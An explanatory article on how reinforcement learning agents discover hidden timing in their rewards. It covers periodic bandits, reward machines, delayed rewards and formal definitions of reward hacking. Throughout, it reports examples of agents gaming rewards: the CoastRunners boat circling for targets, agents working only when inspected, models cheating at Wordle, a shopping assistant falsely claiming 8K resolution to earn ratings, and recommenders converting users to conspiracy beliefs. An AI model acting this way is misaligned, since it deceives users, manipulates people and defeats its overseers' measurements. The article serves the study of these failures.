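# How reinforcement learning agents infer and exploit hidden timing in their reward

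## What hidden timing in reward means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher total reward. Researchers use the method to teach simulated robots to walk, game-playing programs to win, and language models to write code that passes tests.

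Rewards often follow timing rules that the agent isn't told about. For example, a game may restock its prizes at intervals, a simulator may stop after a thousand steps, or a customer may rate advice about a product before trying it. An agent that adapts to such a rule may do its job better, but it may also learn to do the job only when someone measures its performance. Some studies test whether agents can keep time and others examine how agents cheat on their rewards, but few show a single agent working out a hidden timing rule and then using it against the designer's purpose.

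### The basic terms

Take a robot that cleans an office at night. Its state is its situation at one moment: where it stands, how much charge it has, which bins are full. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action, such as "with a low battery, go to the charger". An episode is one complete run from a fresh start to an end, here one night's work. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

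G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return at the start. With γ at 0.99 it adds about 0.91, and with γ at 0 only the next reward counts. The discount factor helps set the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead a reward can be and still influence what the agent learns to do now.

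Much of the theory also makes the Markov assumption, which for rewards means that reward depends only on the present state and action. For example, the robot earns a point for emptying a full bin, whatever it did earlier that night. If the building manager instead rewards only the first bin of the night, two moments that look identical to the robot can earn different rewards, and the assumption fails. It holds again if the robot can also observe whether it has already earned its point that night, so the assumption failed because the state description left out that fact. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that tasks with history-dependent reward are arguably the norm in practice.

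### Five forms of hidden timing

Hidden temporal structure is any dependence of reward on time, order or history that the agent isn't told about and can't see in its current observation. The designer need not have concealed it deliberately. A rule that depends on elapsed time, for example, would no longer be hidden if the screen showed a countdown.

Deadlines and episode ends are the simplest form of hidden timing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with two states, A and B. Jumping from A to B gives a reward of 1, but the agent is then trapped in B and receives −1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, the total reward is 1 for jumping on the last step, 0 for jumping on the ninth and −4 for jumping on the fifth. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. Without that information,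 every moment in A looks the same, and according to the paper the best the agent can do is stay there. To such an agent, the episode also seems to end at random, and the apparent risk of it ending in a given state depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent always stays in its starting state, it sees the episode end there about once every T steps, where T is the episode length, but if it always leaves immediately, it never sees the episode end there.

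Other rewards come periodically or on a schedule. If a parking warden walks the street every hour on the hour, regular drivers learn to feed the meter five minutes before. The agent's position in a repeating cycle is called the phase, and a learner that cannot observe the phase lacks part of the state.

Reward can also depend on past events, as with a café's loyalty card, where the tenth coffee is free only to a customer with nine stamps. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who finds equipment, then digs up gold or platinum, and is paid only on reaching a market, with 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The miner's location alone does not show which payment is due. A reward machine, a small automaton that reads events and outputs reward, can keep track of the earlier events.

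*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case among 26 surprising behaviours, collected mostly from researchers' first-hand accounts. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned reward for every screen unlike those already stored, so each reward depended on everything it had seen before. The designer hoped the agent would explore, but it settled beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens, until he raised the threshold for novelty. The agent only had to learn that one spot kept giving reward, which it could do without working out how reward depended on history.

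Hidden timing can also lie in the order or window of measurement. A pupil who studies only in exam week is exploiting such a window. An agent can likewise save its effort for the window, or move work that would lower its score outside it, as some programs do in speed tests that start the clock late. Pardo and colleagues saw a mild version in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When the agent was given the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the episode ended, which they call a "photo finish".

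Finally, reward may arrive before the consequences of an action appear, as when a diner tips the waiter and falls ill the next morning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models as shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training, but the customer's true utility fell below zero, on a scale where a purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. One trained model claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. When the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and utility rose. The model did not need to know when ratings arrive to learn the harmful behavior, because training rewarded it for ratings given before the customer knew how the purchase had turned out.

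### Proxy reward, true objective and reward hacking

The rating is a proxy reward, the number designers use to train or score the agent, while the customer's actual benefit is the true objective, which they wanted that number to stand for. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a clever "easy" solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent", and gives the example of an office robot that switches off its vision so that it finds no mess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation among the many related terms in the literature.

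A timing exploit is behaviour that raises measured reward by adapting to when, or in what order, the measurement happens, while serving the designer's aim less well. A slow exploit needs several steps of preparation, or a long wait, before it raises measured reward. Feeding the meter at five to the hour is a timing exploit that involves hardly any wait, whereas spending a week befriending the warden would be a slow exploit.

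Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Their example is a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 but reduces the number of clean rooms from two to one. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

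That second case is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the reward for each state-action pair times how often the policy visits that pair. If two rewards weight the visits differently, some small shift in visits will usually raise one return and lower the other.

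The definition is relative to a set of policies, and for timing this matters a great deal. Suppose that a room gets dirty every hour, an inspector looks in every third hour and pays 1 if the room is clean, and each cleaning costs the robot 0.1. The owner wants the room clean all the time. Over one three-hour cycle the totals are:

| Policy | Proxy return | Hours clean |
|---|---|---|
| Never clean | 0 | 0 |
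| Clean every hour | 0.7 | 3 |
| Clean only for the inspection | 0.9 | 1 |

A robot with no clock and no memory can choose only how often to clean. If it cleans with probability p in each hour, it earns 0.7p and keeps the room clean for 3p hours on average. The two figures rise together, so the reward is unhackable over these policies. A robot that can count to three can also use the policy in the bottom row, and switching to it from the middle row raises the robot's pay but gives the owner two fewer clean hours. The payment rule is the same for both robots, so the reward becomes hackable only because the second robot can keep time.

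Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable does not tell anyone whether the trained policy will be good, bad or disastrous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive, since almost every useful proxy fails it, and asks for a threshold on true reward below which behaviour counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this alternative. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true return than the reference policy.

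In the inspected room, whether the timed cleaner counts as a hacker depends on the reference. With one clean hour per cycle, it is a hacker compared with a robot that cleans at random half the time and achieves 1.5 clean hours, but an improvement on one that cleans a quarter of the time. The definition that uses a reference is closer to what a designer would complain about, but Skalse and colleagues' version needs no baseline and can be used to spot trouble before any training.

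### How an agent can pick up a timing rule

One way an agent can come to exploit hidden timing is through weight updates over many episodes. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's network so that actions followed by high return become more likely. If a walking rhythm happens to match the reward cycle, training strengthens that rhythm. The trained policy may then fit the schedule closely but have no way to detect a change in it.

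An agent with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, can count steps or remember an earlier event within an episode. Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies, the agent needs only the elapsed time, which it could measure itself from the start of the episode. However, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of agents that learn to adapt to new tasks, describes recurrent agents as very sensitive to their initialisation and to the length of history that the internal state captures.

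Language models can also reason over their input. If it includes a record of earlier actions and scores, the model can infer a rule from them. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is not limited to language models, uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for this kind of improvement, which happens while the network computes its output and doesn't change its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle *Wordle* in a row, with a record of earlier games and a way to cheat planted in the environment. Models that cheated often needed several games to find the trick, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The trick had nothing to do with timing, but a model could discover a reward schedule over repeated rounds in the same way.

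Real systems mix the routes. The agent in *METTA* (2026), for example, has slow weight updates during training, one memory that works within an episode and another that gathers information across episodes. An experimenter can still tell the routes apart by disabling them one at a time (freezing the weights, resetting the memory, or deleting the earlier rounds from the prompt) and checking whether the timed behaviour persists.

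A coding agent that opens the scoring script and finds the line where the timer starts has learnt the timing without inferring it from rewards, so the timing is no longer hidden from that agent. The agent may still exploit the timing, and the exploit may be harmful. Such an exploit is evidence that the agent is willing to exploit timing, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could have discovered the rule from its scores alone.

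### Three questions to ask of a study

A study of hidden timing in reward can test whether an agent's behaviour fits the timing, whether the behaviour shifts to match when someone changes the timing, and whether the agent does worse on the true objective. It can answer any one of these questions without answering the other two, as a much-cited case shows.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This behaviour fits a periodic reward but not the game's true objective,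 which most people understand to be finishing the race.

It is much less clear whether the agent had learnt the period. A boat that steers towards targets whenever they appear on the screen would look just as well timed as one that kept time, and so would a boat whose turning circle happened to take the right number of seconds. Only changing the interval could separate these explanations, and OpenAI's account includes no run in which the targets returned sooner or later than before. In such a run, an agent that kept time would adjust its circle, or at least go on arriving at the old moment for a while.

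*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers a template for that kind of test, though it changed which exploit earned reward rather than when the reward arrived. The experimenters took a model that had learnt to hack a reward with three known families of exploit, then blocked two of them without telling the model. As training went on, hacking concentrated on whichever family was still rewarded. When they made the reward purely random instead, their measure of the model's reasoning about exploits fell from 0.74 back towards the honest baseline of about 0.15 within 70 training steps. A timing study could adapt both interventions by shifting the reward schedule in one arm and scrambling it in another. Because the model kept training throughout, such a result shows that weight updates track the new rule. Showing that a finished agent can detect the change without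 further training would require freezing its weights.

Whether exploiting hidden timing is harmful depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim was for Hopper to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, its fall at the end is a good strategy, like a sprinter's dive at the tape. Pardo and colleagues point out that the same policy is useless if the aim was a robot that keeps moving indefinitely, because the robot would end up on the ground a moment after the measurement stopped.

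## What theory says a learner can recover about unstated timing

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and its owner wants it to work all the time. Each step of work reduces its reward by 1 for the energy used, and idling has no penalty. On every fifth step, an inspector checks on the robot and gives it a reward of 10 if it is working. A robot that always works gets a net reward of 5 per five-step cycle. A robot that works only on the inspected step gets 9, and the owner gets one step of work instead of five.

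A robot with no clock and no memory can't earn 9 per cycle. Like the cleaning robot in the inspected room, it can choose only how often to work. If it works with probability p at each step, it earns an average of 10p − 5p = 5p per cycle, so the most it can earn is 5, by working at every step.

Memory raises that ceiling one step at a time. After a payment the robot can infer that the inspector has just been. If it remembers its last few rewards, it can idle for that many steps after each payment and then work until the next one:

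| Rewards remembered | Steps worked per cycle | Earnings per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 |

Random inspection is an obvious remedy because it would leave the robot no timing pattern to track.

The robot also has to discover the inspector's schedule. While it idles, it receives 0 on every step, inspected or not, so it learns nothing about the schedule. If it works for ten steps in a row, it sees two rewards and the gap between them. It earns 10 in that time, while a robot that already knew the schedule would have earned 18. Theorists have worked out how large this shortfall is for several kinds of hidden timing, and what the learner has to know at the start.

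### Rewards that repeat

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward. *Periodic Bandits and Wireless Network Selection* (Oh, Appavoo and Gilbert, 2019) gives an example with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 in odd-numbered hours and 0 in even ones, and the other does the reverse. A player who learns the pattern gets 1 every hour. EXP3, a standard algorithm that shifts its choices towards the arms with the best record, misses the pattern and averages one half, the same as each arm. If the reward rotates among K arms, the best fixed choice gets only 1/K of the available reward.

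EXP3 fails here because its designers measured it against a weak benchmark. They used regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of a better-informed strategy. EXP3 guarantees low regret against a strategy that always picks the best single arm, but in the odd/even game that strategy also earns half. A strategy that picks the best arm at every step would be too strong a benchmark. Oh and colleagues prove that when the rewards can follow any sequence, every algorithm falls behind such a strategy at a steady rate in the worst case.

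They therefore chose a rival in between, who may repeat any cycle of choices up to some maximum length P. If the learner knew that the right period was τ, it could run τ separate copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, for instance one for odd hours and one for even hours. Its regret over T steps would then grow like √(τKT). Their own algorithm, Periodic EXP4, starts with a list F of possible patterns and without knowing which is right. It treats each way of assigning arms to a pattern as an expert, and gives more weight to the experts that have done well. Its regret is at most of the order of

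√(PKT log K + KT log |F|).

The first term accounts for the reward lost while learning which arm to play at each position in the cycle. The second accounts for the reward lost by not knowing the pattern, and it rises only with the logarithm of the number of patterns on the list. With two arms and every period from 1 to 24 hours on the list, the second term is about a fifth of the first, ignoring constants. In simulations of phones choosing between wireless networks whose speeds followed regular patterns, Periodic EXP4 learned the patterns and far outperformed EXP3, even when the experimenters added noise.

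*Learning and Optimization with Seasonal Patterns* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2020) allows each arm to have its own unknown period. It assumes that each arm's average reward repeats, with random noise on top. This assumption makes it possible to measure the method against the strong benchmark, which picks the best arm at every step. The method has two stages, one to find the periods and one to learn the rewards.

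In the first stage, the learner pulls each arm about √(T/K) times in a row and looks for repeating patterns in the rewards. It uses the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series of numbers rises and falls at each frequency. A reward that repeats every four steps can produce peaks at a quarter and at half a cycle per step, while noise produces a low, uneven background. Because the sample is short, each peak also leaks into neighbouring frequencies. The learner calculates a threshold high enough to exclude both the noise and the leakage, then matches the highest peak above it to the nearest fraction with a small denominator. It then ignores the frequencies around that peak and looks for the next one. When no peaks remain above the threshold, it estimates the arm's period as the shortest one that fits all the peaks it found.

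The paper illustrates this with an arm whose reward repeats every four steps, and 50 pulls are enough to show both peaks clearly. The example falls slightly outside the method's own conditions, which cover only periods of up to three steps with 50 pulls.

In the second stage, the learner treats each arm at each phase as a separate arm. An arm with a seven-step cycle becomes seven arms, each with its own average and margin of error. At every step, the learner compares the averages for the arms' current phases. If one is still too uncertain, it plays that arm to improve the estimate. Otherwise it drops the arms that are clearly worse and repeats the check with a stricter margin, until it is confident enough to play the best. With three arms whose periods are 7, 11 and 13 steps, it has 31 averages to learn. Treating the three cycles as one joint cycle would be impractical, because the combination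 repeats only every 1,001 steps.

Chen and colleagues prove that the regret grows roughly like the square root of T times the sum of the periods. Quadrupling the number of steps, T, therefore doubles the total regret and halves the regret per step. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general than the square root of T times the longest period, even if it knows all the periods in advance. When there are only a few arms, the two rates are nearly the same, so not knowing the periods in advance adds very little regret.

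The guarantee holds only if the learner knows from the start that rewards are periodic, each rhythm stands out from the noise, and the periods are short compared with the length of the run. With the recommended settings, a period must be less than half the fourth root of T/K. For the parcel robot, which has two actions and a five-step cycle, this means more than 20,000 steps. Doubling the period multiplies the requirement by 16. A learner that chooses hourly and faces a weekly cycle of 168 hours would need over 12 billion steps for each arm. The method may well succeed with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

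In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the player's actions can change the state. The next state and the reward depend on the present state and action; the robot's battery, for example, runs down as it works. Aniket and Chattopadhyay (2022), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP*, study processes in which these dependencies change in a cycle that repeats every N steps. They add the phase to the state, so that "battery half full" becomes "battery half full, third step of five". In the enlarged process the rules no longer change with time, so methods for ordinary MDPs apply with small adjustments. The parcel robot's single state becomes five. Working loses 1 in each of the first four and gains 9 in the fifth, so a robot that learns these values separately will stop working in the first four.

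The learner in this study knows N at the start, so the result is about using a known period, not discovering it. The regret of the study's algorithm, PUCRL2, grows with √(T log T) and, according to the study, in proportion to N. However, the bound also includes the time it takes to travel between the enlarged states. This factor grows with N too, because the robot may have to wait almost a full cycle for a given phase, so the bound grows faster than in proportion to N.

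On a small problem with two states, two actions and 6,000 steps, PUCRL2 collected more reward than three competing algorithms at periods of both 5 and 15. One competitor, BORL, was designed for changing environments, but its guarantee weakens as the total amount of change increases, and a repeating cycle adds change throughout the run. A learner designed only to tolerate change can therefore miss a cycle that a learner looking for one would find.

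### Rewards that depend on past events

A clock doesn't help if the reward depends on what happened earlier, as it did for the miner paid at the market. A reward machine can keep track of such events. It has a finite number of states, including a start state, and at each step it reads the events that have just occurred, such as "coffee collected". Its current state and those events determine the reward and the machine's next state, so the state holds everything about the past that still matters for the reward.

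Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car that earns 1 for reaching its destination without breaking the rules at junctions. On a priority road it must not stop, and on an ordinary road it must stop for exactly one step. The machine has four states:

- **Priority road:** stopping at a junction leads to "violation". Turning into an ordinary road leads to "ordinary road". Reaching the destination pays 1.
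- **Ordinary road:** stopping at a junction leads to "stopped". Driving straight through leads to "violation".
- **Stopped:** stopping for another step leads to "violation". Driving on leads to "priority road" or "ordinary road", depending on where the car ends up.
- **Violation:** the machine stays here and pays nothing more.

A car's position doesn't reveal whether it has already stopped at a junction or broke a rule three streets ago. In the study, the learner isn't given the state machine that tracks this history. It guesses one, trains as if the guess were correct, and revises the guess when a reward contradicts it.

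The parcel robot is an example, because a five-step clock is also a reward machine, with five states in a ring. Suppose the learner first guesses a machine with one state that always gives a reward of 0. The robot then happens to work for ten steps and receives −1 four times, then 9 (a reward of 10 minus 1 for working), then the same again. This contradicts the guess, so the learner stores the whole episode and looks for the smallest machine that would have produced those rewards. One state isn't enough, because the same event sometimes gives −1 and sometimes 9. The machine needs at least five states, with each step of work moving it one place round the ring.

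The stored episode contains no idling, so the learner has to guess what idling does. If its new machine stays in the same state when the robot idles, the machine gives a reward for every fifth step of work, no matter how many idle steps come in between. Idling would then only delay the reward, so the robot learns to work all the time.

However, the robot sometimes takes a random action to explore. In one episode it idles on the second step, and the payment still arrives on the fifth, after only four steps of work. This doesn't fit the loyalty card, so the learner stores the episode and finds a machine that also advances when the robot idles on the second step. Once the robot has idled by chance at the other points in the cycle, the learned machine is a clock, and training on it leads the robot to work only when the inspector comes. If the robot had never idled, every episode would have fit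 the loyalty card, and the robot would have kept working on every step.

During training, the learner keeps a separate table of action values for each state of its current machine. It can calculate the reward a step would have produced in each of the other machine states, so it updates all the tables after each step.

The method has to look for the smallest machine that fits the records, because a machine with a new state for every recorded step would also fit them but predict nothing. Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. For small cases, a solver can try one state, then two, and so on until a machine fits.

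Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the learner eventually finds an optimal policy and a machine that matches the true one on every sequence of events that can occur. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(m+1) × (a+1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of states in the environment and a is the number in the machine. For one of their experiments, on a grid of 9 by 12 cells, the formula gives more than 10³³ steps, but they used episodes of 1,000. They also replaced the exact search with a faster one that gradually merges states, and the guarantee doesn't hold for that version.

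It nonetheless worked well in practice, and the car learned to drive optimally within 100,000 training steps. A comparison agent used ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, with an added record of which events had occurred so far. It was still earning almost no reward after two million steps. This is probably because such a record can show that the car has stopped at some point but not that it has stopped at this junction, which is what the reward depends on.

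The learner gets substantial help from a list of events that might matter and a way to detect each one. If the reward depended on something that wasn't on the list, such as the colour of the car in front, the learner could search forever without finding the right machine.

Rewards can also depend on chance. In *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that fetches coffee and delivers it to an office. One time in ten the coffee machine malfunctions and makes weak coffee, which earns the robot 0 instead of 1. The same events can lead to different rewards, which no ordinary reward machine can reproduce. They therefore let the reward machine's next state be random. After "coffee collected", it might move to "good coffee" with probability 0.9 and to "weak coffee" with probability 0.1.

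To learn such a machine, the learner picks a sequence of events, gives the agent a temporary bonus for reproducing it, and counts the rewards that follow. It treats two histories as equivalent unless their rewards differ by more than chance could plausibly explain. With this test, telling a coffee machine that fails a tenth of the time from one that never fails would take more than 5,700 deliveries from each. The paper doesn't prove that the learner converges on the right machine.

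They also reconstructed a machine from 10,000 runs of a single good policy. It correctly showed that the coffee was unreliable. But it omitted the decorations on the office floor, which end the task if the robot steps on them, because the robot always walked around them under that policy. An agent can learn only the parts of a reward rule that its own behaviour triggers.

### Payments that arrive in a lump

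*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) defines a delayed-reward MDP to model the many tasks that give a single reward for a long stretch of work. The agent sees each new state immediately but receives a reward only at the end of an interval, whose length may vary at random. The reward can depend on everything that happened during the interval.

Han and colleagues show that an agent can always act optimally if it remembers everything since the last reward. In some cases, knowing only its current state and the number of steps since that reward isn't enough. For example, a waiter might take an order for either tea or coffee, walk to a kitchen that looks the same either way, and get paid at the end if he brings the right drink. With only a stopwatch, he would know when to pick up a drink but not which one. If the two orders are equally common,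 he will be right half the time using the stopwatch alone and every time if he remembers the order.

Standard methods have trouble with lump rewards even in simpler cases. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots, estimates the value of an action from the current state and learns from stored experience. A lump reward also depends on earlier actions in the same interval, and many of the stored actions were chosen by policies the agent no longer follows. The estimate for the current action therefore includes credit or blame that belongs to those earlier actions. It is also noisy, because the reward is zero at most steps and large at a few.

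Han and colleagues instead estimate value from the whole sequence since the last reward. They split the estimate into one part for the history and another for the current step, which makes training more stable. On five simulated robot tasks with a reward every 20 steps, their method performed almost as well as an agent rewarded at every step. Their convergence proof applies only when the past doesn't affect which of two continuations is better. It doesn't cover the waiter's pay, since tea is better than coffee after one order and worse after the other.

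Another solution is to divide the lump into a reward for each step, which researchers call return decomposition. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, train a neural network that takes the state and action at a single step and outputs a reward, f(s, a), for that step. The rewards for all the steps in an episode have to add up to the lump, R:

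R = f(s₀, a₀) + f(s₁, a₁) + … + f(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)

A single episode's total reward can be divided among its steps in endless ways, but comparing episodes narrows them down. If two shifts are identical except that the robot worked during the second step of one, and that shift's total reward was 1 lower, then working during the second step must be worth −1.

On a small grid with a few rewards and penalties, a Q-learning agent that received only the total at the end did no better than chance. With InferNet's rewards, it did as well as an agent that saw the true reward at every step. On 40 Atari games, agents trained on InferNet's rewards beat agents trained on only the total in 32, and matched or beat agents trained on the true step-by-step rewards in 8. In these tests, the experimenters created the total by adding up ordinary rewards, so a correct way to divide it always existed. No correct division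 exists in the waiter example, because the value of picking up tea depends on an order that the kitchen doesn't show.

InferNet's effect on the parcel robot depends on whether the robot can see the step number. Suppose the robot now gets a single payment at the end of each five-step shift, equal to 10 if it was working on the fifth step, minus 1 for each step of work. If the state includes the step number, InferNet can learn that work is worth −1 on each of the first four steps and 9 on the last. Without the step number, InferNet has to give every step of work the same reward, because it carries no memory from one step to the next. If the robot works on k of the five steps, chosen at random, it works on the fifth step with probability k/5, so the payment averages 10 × k/5 − k = k. The best fit is therefore a reward of 1 for each step of work and 0 for idling, and a robot trained on those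 rewards works all the time, as its owner wanted.

RUDDER, an earlier method that Han and colleagues used for comparison, divides the lump of reward with a recurrent network, which could in principle count to five by itself. RUDDER learned slowly in their robot tasks, and they suspect this is because it learns only from the current policy's experience.

### What an ordinary agent lacks

Each of these learners begins with some knowledge about the form of the timing rule:

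| Method | What the learner has at the start | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | A list of possible patterns | The best pattern, and the best arm at each position |
| Chen and colleagues | The fact that rewards repeat | Each arm's period, and its average reward at each phase |
| Aniket and Chattopadhyay | The exact period | How states and rewards behave at each phase |
| Xu and colleagues | A list of relevant events | The reward machine and a policy |
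| Velasquez and colleagues | A list of relevant events | The reward machine, including its probabilities |
| Han and colleagues | The time of the last payment | The value of each sequence of actions |
| Sanz Ausin and colleagues | The assumption that the lump is a sum of step rewards | The reward for each step |

Most of them also rely on the rule staying the same. Chen and colleagues' learner estimates the periods once, at the start, so if the inspector switched to every seventh step, it would keep using a five-step cycle. Xu and colleagues' learner would detect that its predictions had failed, but it never discards old episodes, so if the same events earned one reward before the change and another after it, no reward machine could fit both. Periodic EXP4 keeps adjusting its weights, and in simulations it adapted fairly quickly when network speeds changed.

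These papers also treat adapting to the timing as a success, because they have only one reward and no separate true objective. A clothes shop that learns to raise coat prices in autumn uses the same ability as a parcel robot that learns when the inspector comes. The theorems therefore support the claim that a learner can infer hidden timing from its rewards, but they don't show how often doing so would harm the designer's aims.

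A deep reinforcement learning agent usually has no component for finding periods or building reward machines. If it sees only the current observation, and the observation contains no clue to the phase, it can't earn more than 5, just like the robot without a clock. A recurrent network could represent the policy that earns 9, but none of these theorems shows that training would find that policy, so we need experiments to find out whether trained networks learn to keep time.

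In one respect, the parcel robot's exploit should be easy to find through training. Each extra step of idling after a payment immediately raises the robot's earnings by 1, so an agent with enough memory could move from 5 to 9 through small improvements alone.

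## When a slow exploit pays more than the intended behaviour

A slow exploit lowers an agent's reward before raising it, unlike the parcel robot's idling. Suppose a sorting robot in a warehouse receives a reward of 1 for every parcel that passes a scanner, and it sorts one parcel per step. The robot could instead stop sorting and take some time to bend the conveyor belt into a loop. The loop would carry the same parcels past the scanner repeatedly, and the robot would then receive a reward of 3 per step without sorting anything.

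### The break-even delay

Let h be the pay per step for the intended work, g the pay per step from the exploit, and d the number of unpaid steps that the exploit takes to prepare. An agent that does the intended work for ever has a return of

h + γh + γ²h + … = h / (1 − γ).

The exploit's payments form the same kind of sum but start d steps later, which shrinks the total by a factor of γ^d. Its return is γ^d × g / (1 − γ). The exploit is therefore worth more when

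γ^d > h/g.

For the robot, h/g is one third, which gives these limits:

| Discount factor | Longest worthwhile preparation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 109 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,098 steps |

Each time γ moves ten times closer to 1, the limit on preparation time grows about tenfold. Increasing the exploit's reward has a much weaker effect. Raising it from 3 to 9 per step would only double the limit. With γ at 0.9, a preparation of 109 steps would be worthwhile only if the exploit's reward were about 97,000 times that of the intended behaviour.

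These limits are for a robot that earns nothing while it prepares. If it earns p per step while preparing, the condition becomes γ^d > (h − p)/(g − p). A robot that could build the loop while sorting at half speed would accept up to 160 steps of preparation at a discount factor of 0.99. If it could build the loop without sorting any fewer parcels, it would accept a delay of any length at any discount factor above 0. Discounting therefore deters an exploit least when the agent can prepare it while still earning its usual reward.

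Discounting can also interfere with legitimate plans. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, where the best discounted plan can miss a goal the agent could reach. An agent can instead maximise its average reward per step. Over an endless run, a wait of any fixed length does not change that average, so the robot would build the loop even if building it took a million steps.

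Some training runs instead use episodes of fixed length and count every reward equally. In an episode of T steps, honest work earns hT and the exploit earns g(T − d), so the exploit wins when

T > d × g/(g − h).

For the robot, the loop earns more than sorting if the episode is longer than 1.5d steps, where d is the number of preparation steps. With 100 steps of preparation, each choice earns 150 in a 150-step episode. In a 200-step episode, the loop earns 300 and sorting earns 200. The same rule applies to the time remaining, so with 140 steps left it is too late to start preparing. If the episode instead has a 1 in 100 chance of ending after any step, the expected returns are the same as with a discount factor of 0.99, and the limit on preparation is again 109 steps.

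### Changing the person who gives the reward

The warehouse robot can't change its payment rule, but when the reward comes from a person's judgement, an agent can also spend time changing the person to get more reward later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (MDP). Instead of the single reward function of an ordinary MDP, it has one for each "cognitive state" of the person, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge an action. Each action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world.

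The model leaves open whose judgement should count if the person's earlier and later selves disagree. Recommender systems that learn from clicks settle the question by default, because they score each step by the person's reaction at that step. If θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's successive cognitive states, such a system maximises

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

The reward for a recommendation depends on what the person has seen before, so its temporal structure is hidden from a system that can't observe the person's cognitive state.

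In one example, a recommender serves Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. It gets a reward of 10 for each step in which it leaves him alone. The first conspiracy theory it shows him gets a reward of −100 but makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system with a horizon of three steps or more gets the most reward by converting him.

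Whether this is an exploit depends on which version of Bob the designer meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues use the same reward values in a second example, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She resents nudges from an AI personal trainer at first but welcomes them once she has some energy. We can't tell from the rewards alone that one system manipulates its user while the other may be helping.

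### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues sum undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, the horizon, and ask at which horizons influencing the person is optimal. Bob's conversion is optimal only at long horizons, whereas clickbait, another of their examples, is optimal only at short ones because it attracts a click now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards.

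The effect also depends on whether the horizon is the length of an episode or how far ahead the system looks. In a two-step episode, the best policy shows news first and clickbait second, when there is no later reward to lose. This resembles the simulated robot Hopper's fall at the end of its run. A recommender that looks two steps ahead and replans after every step never reaches a last step, so it always shows news.

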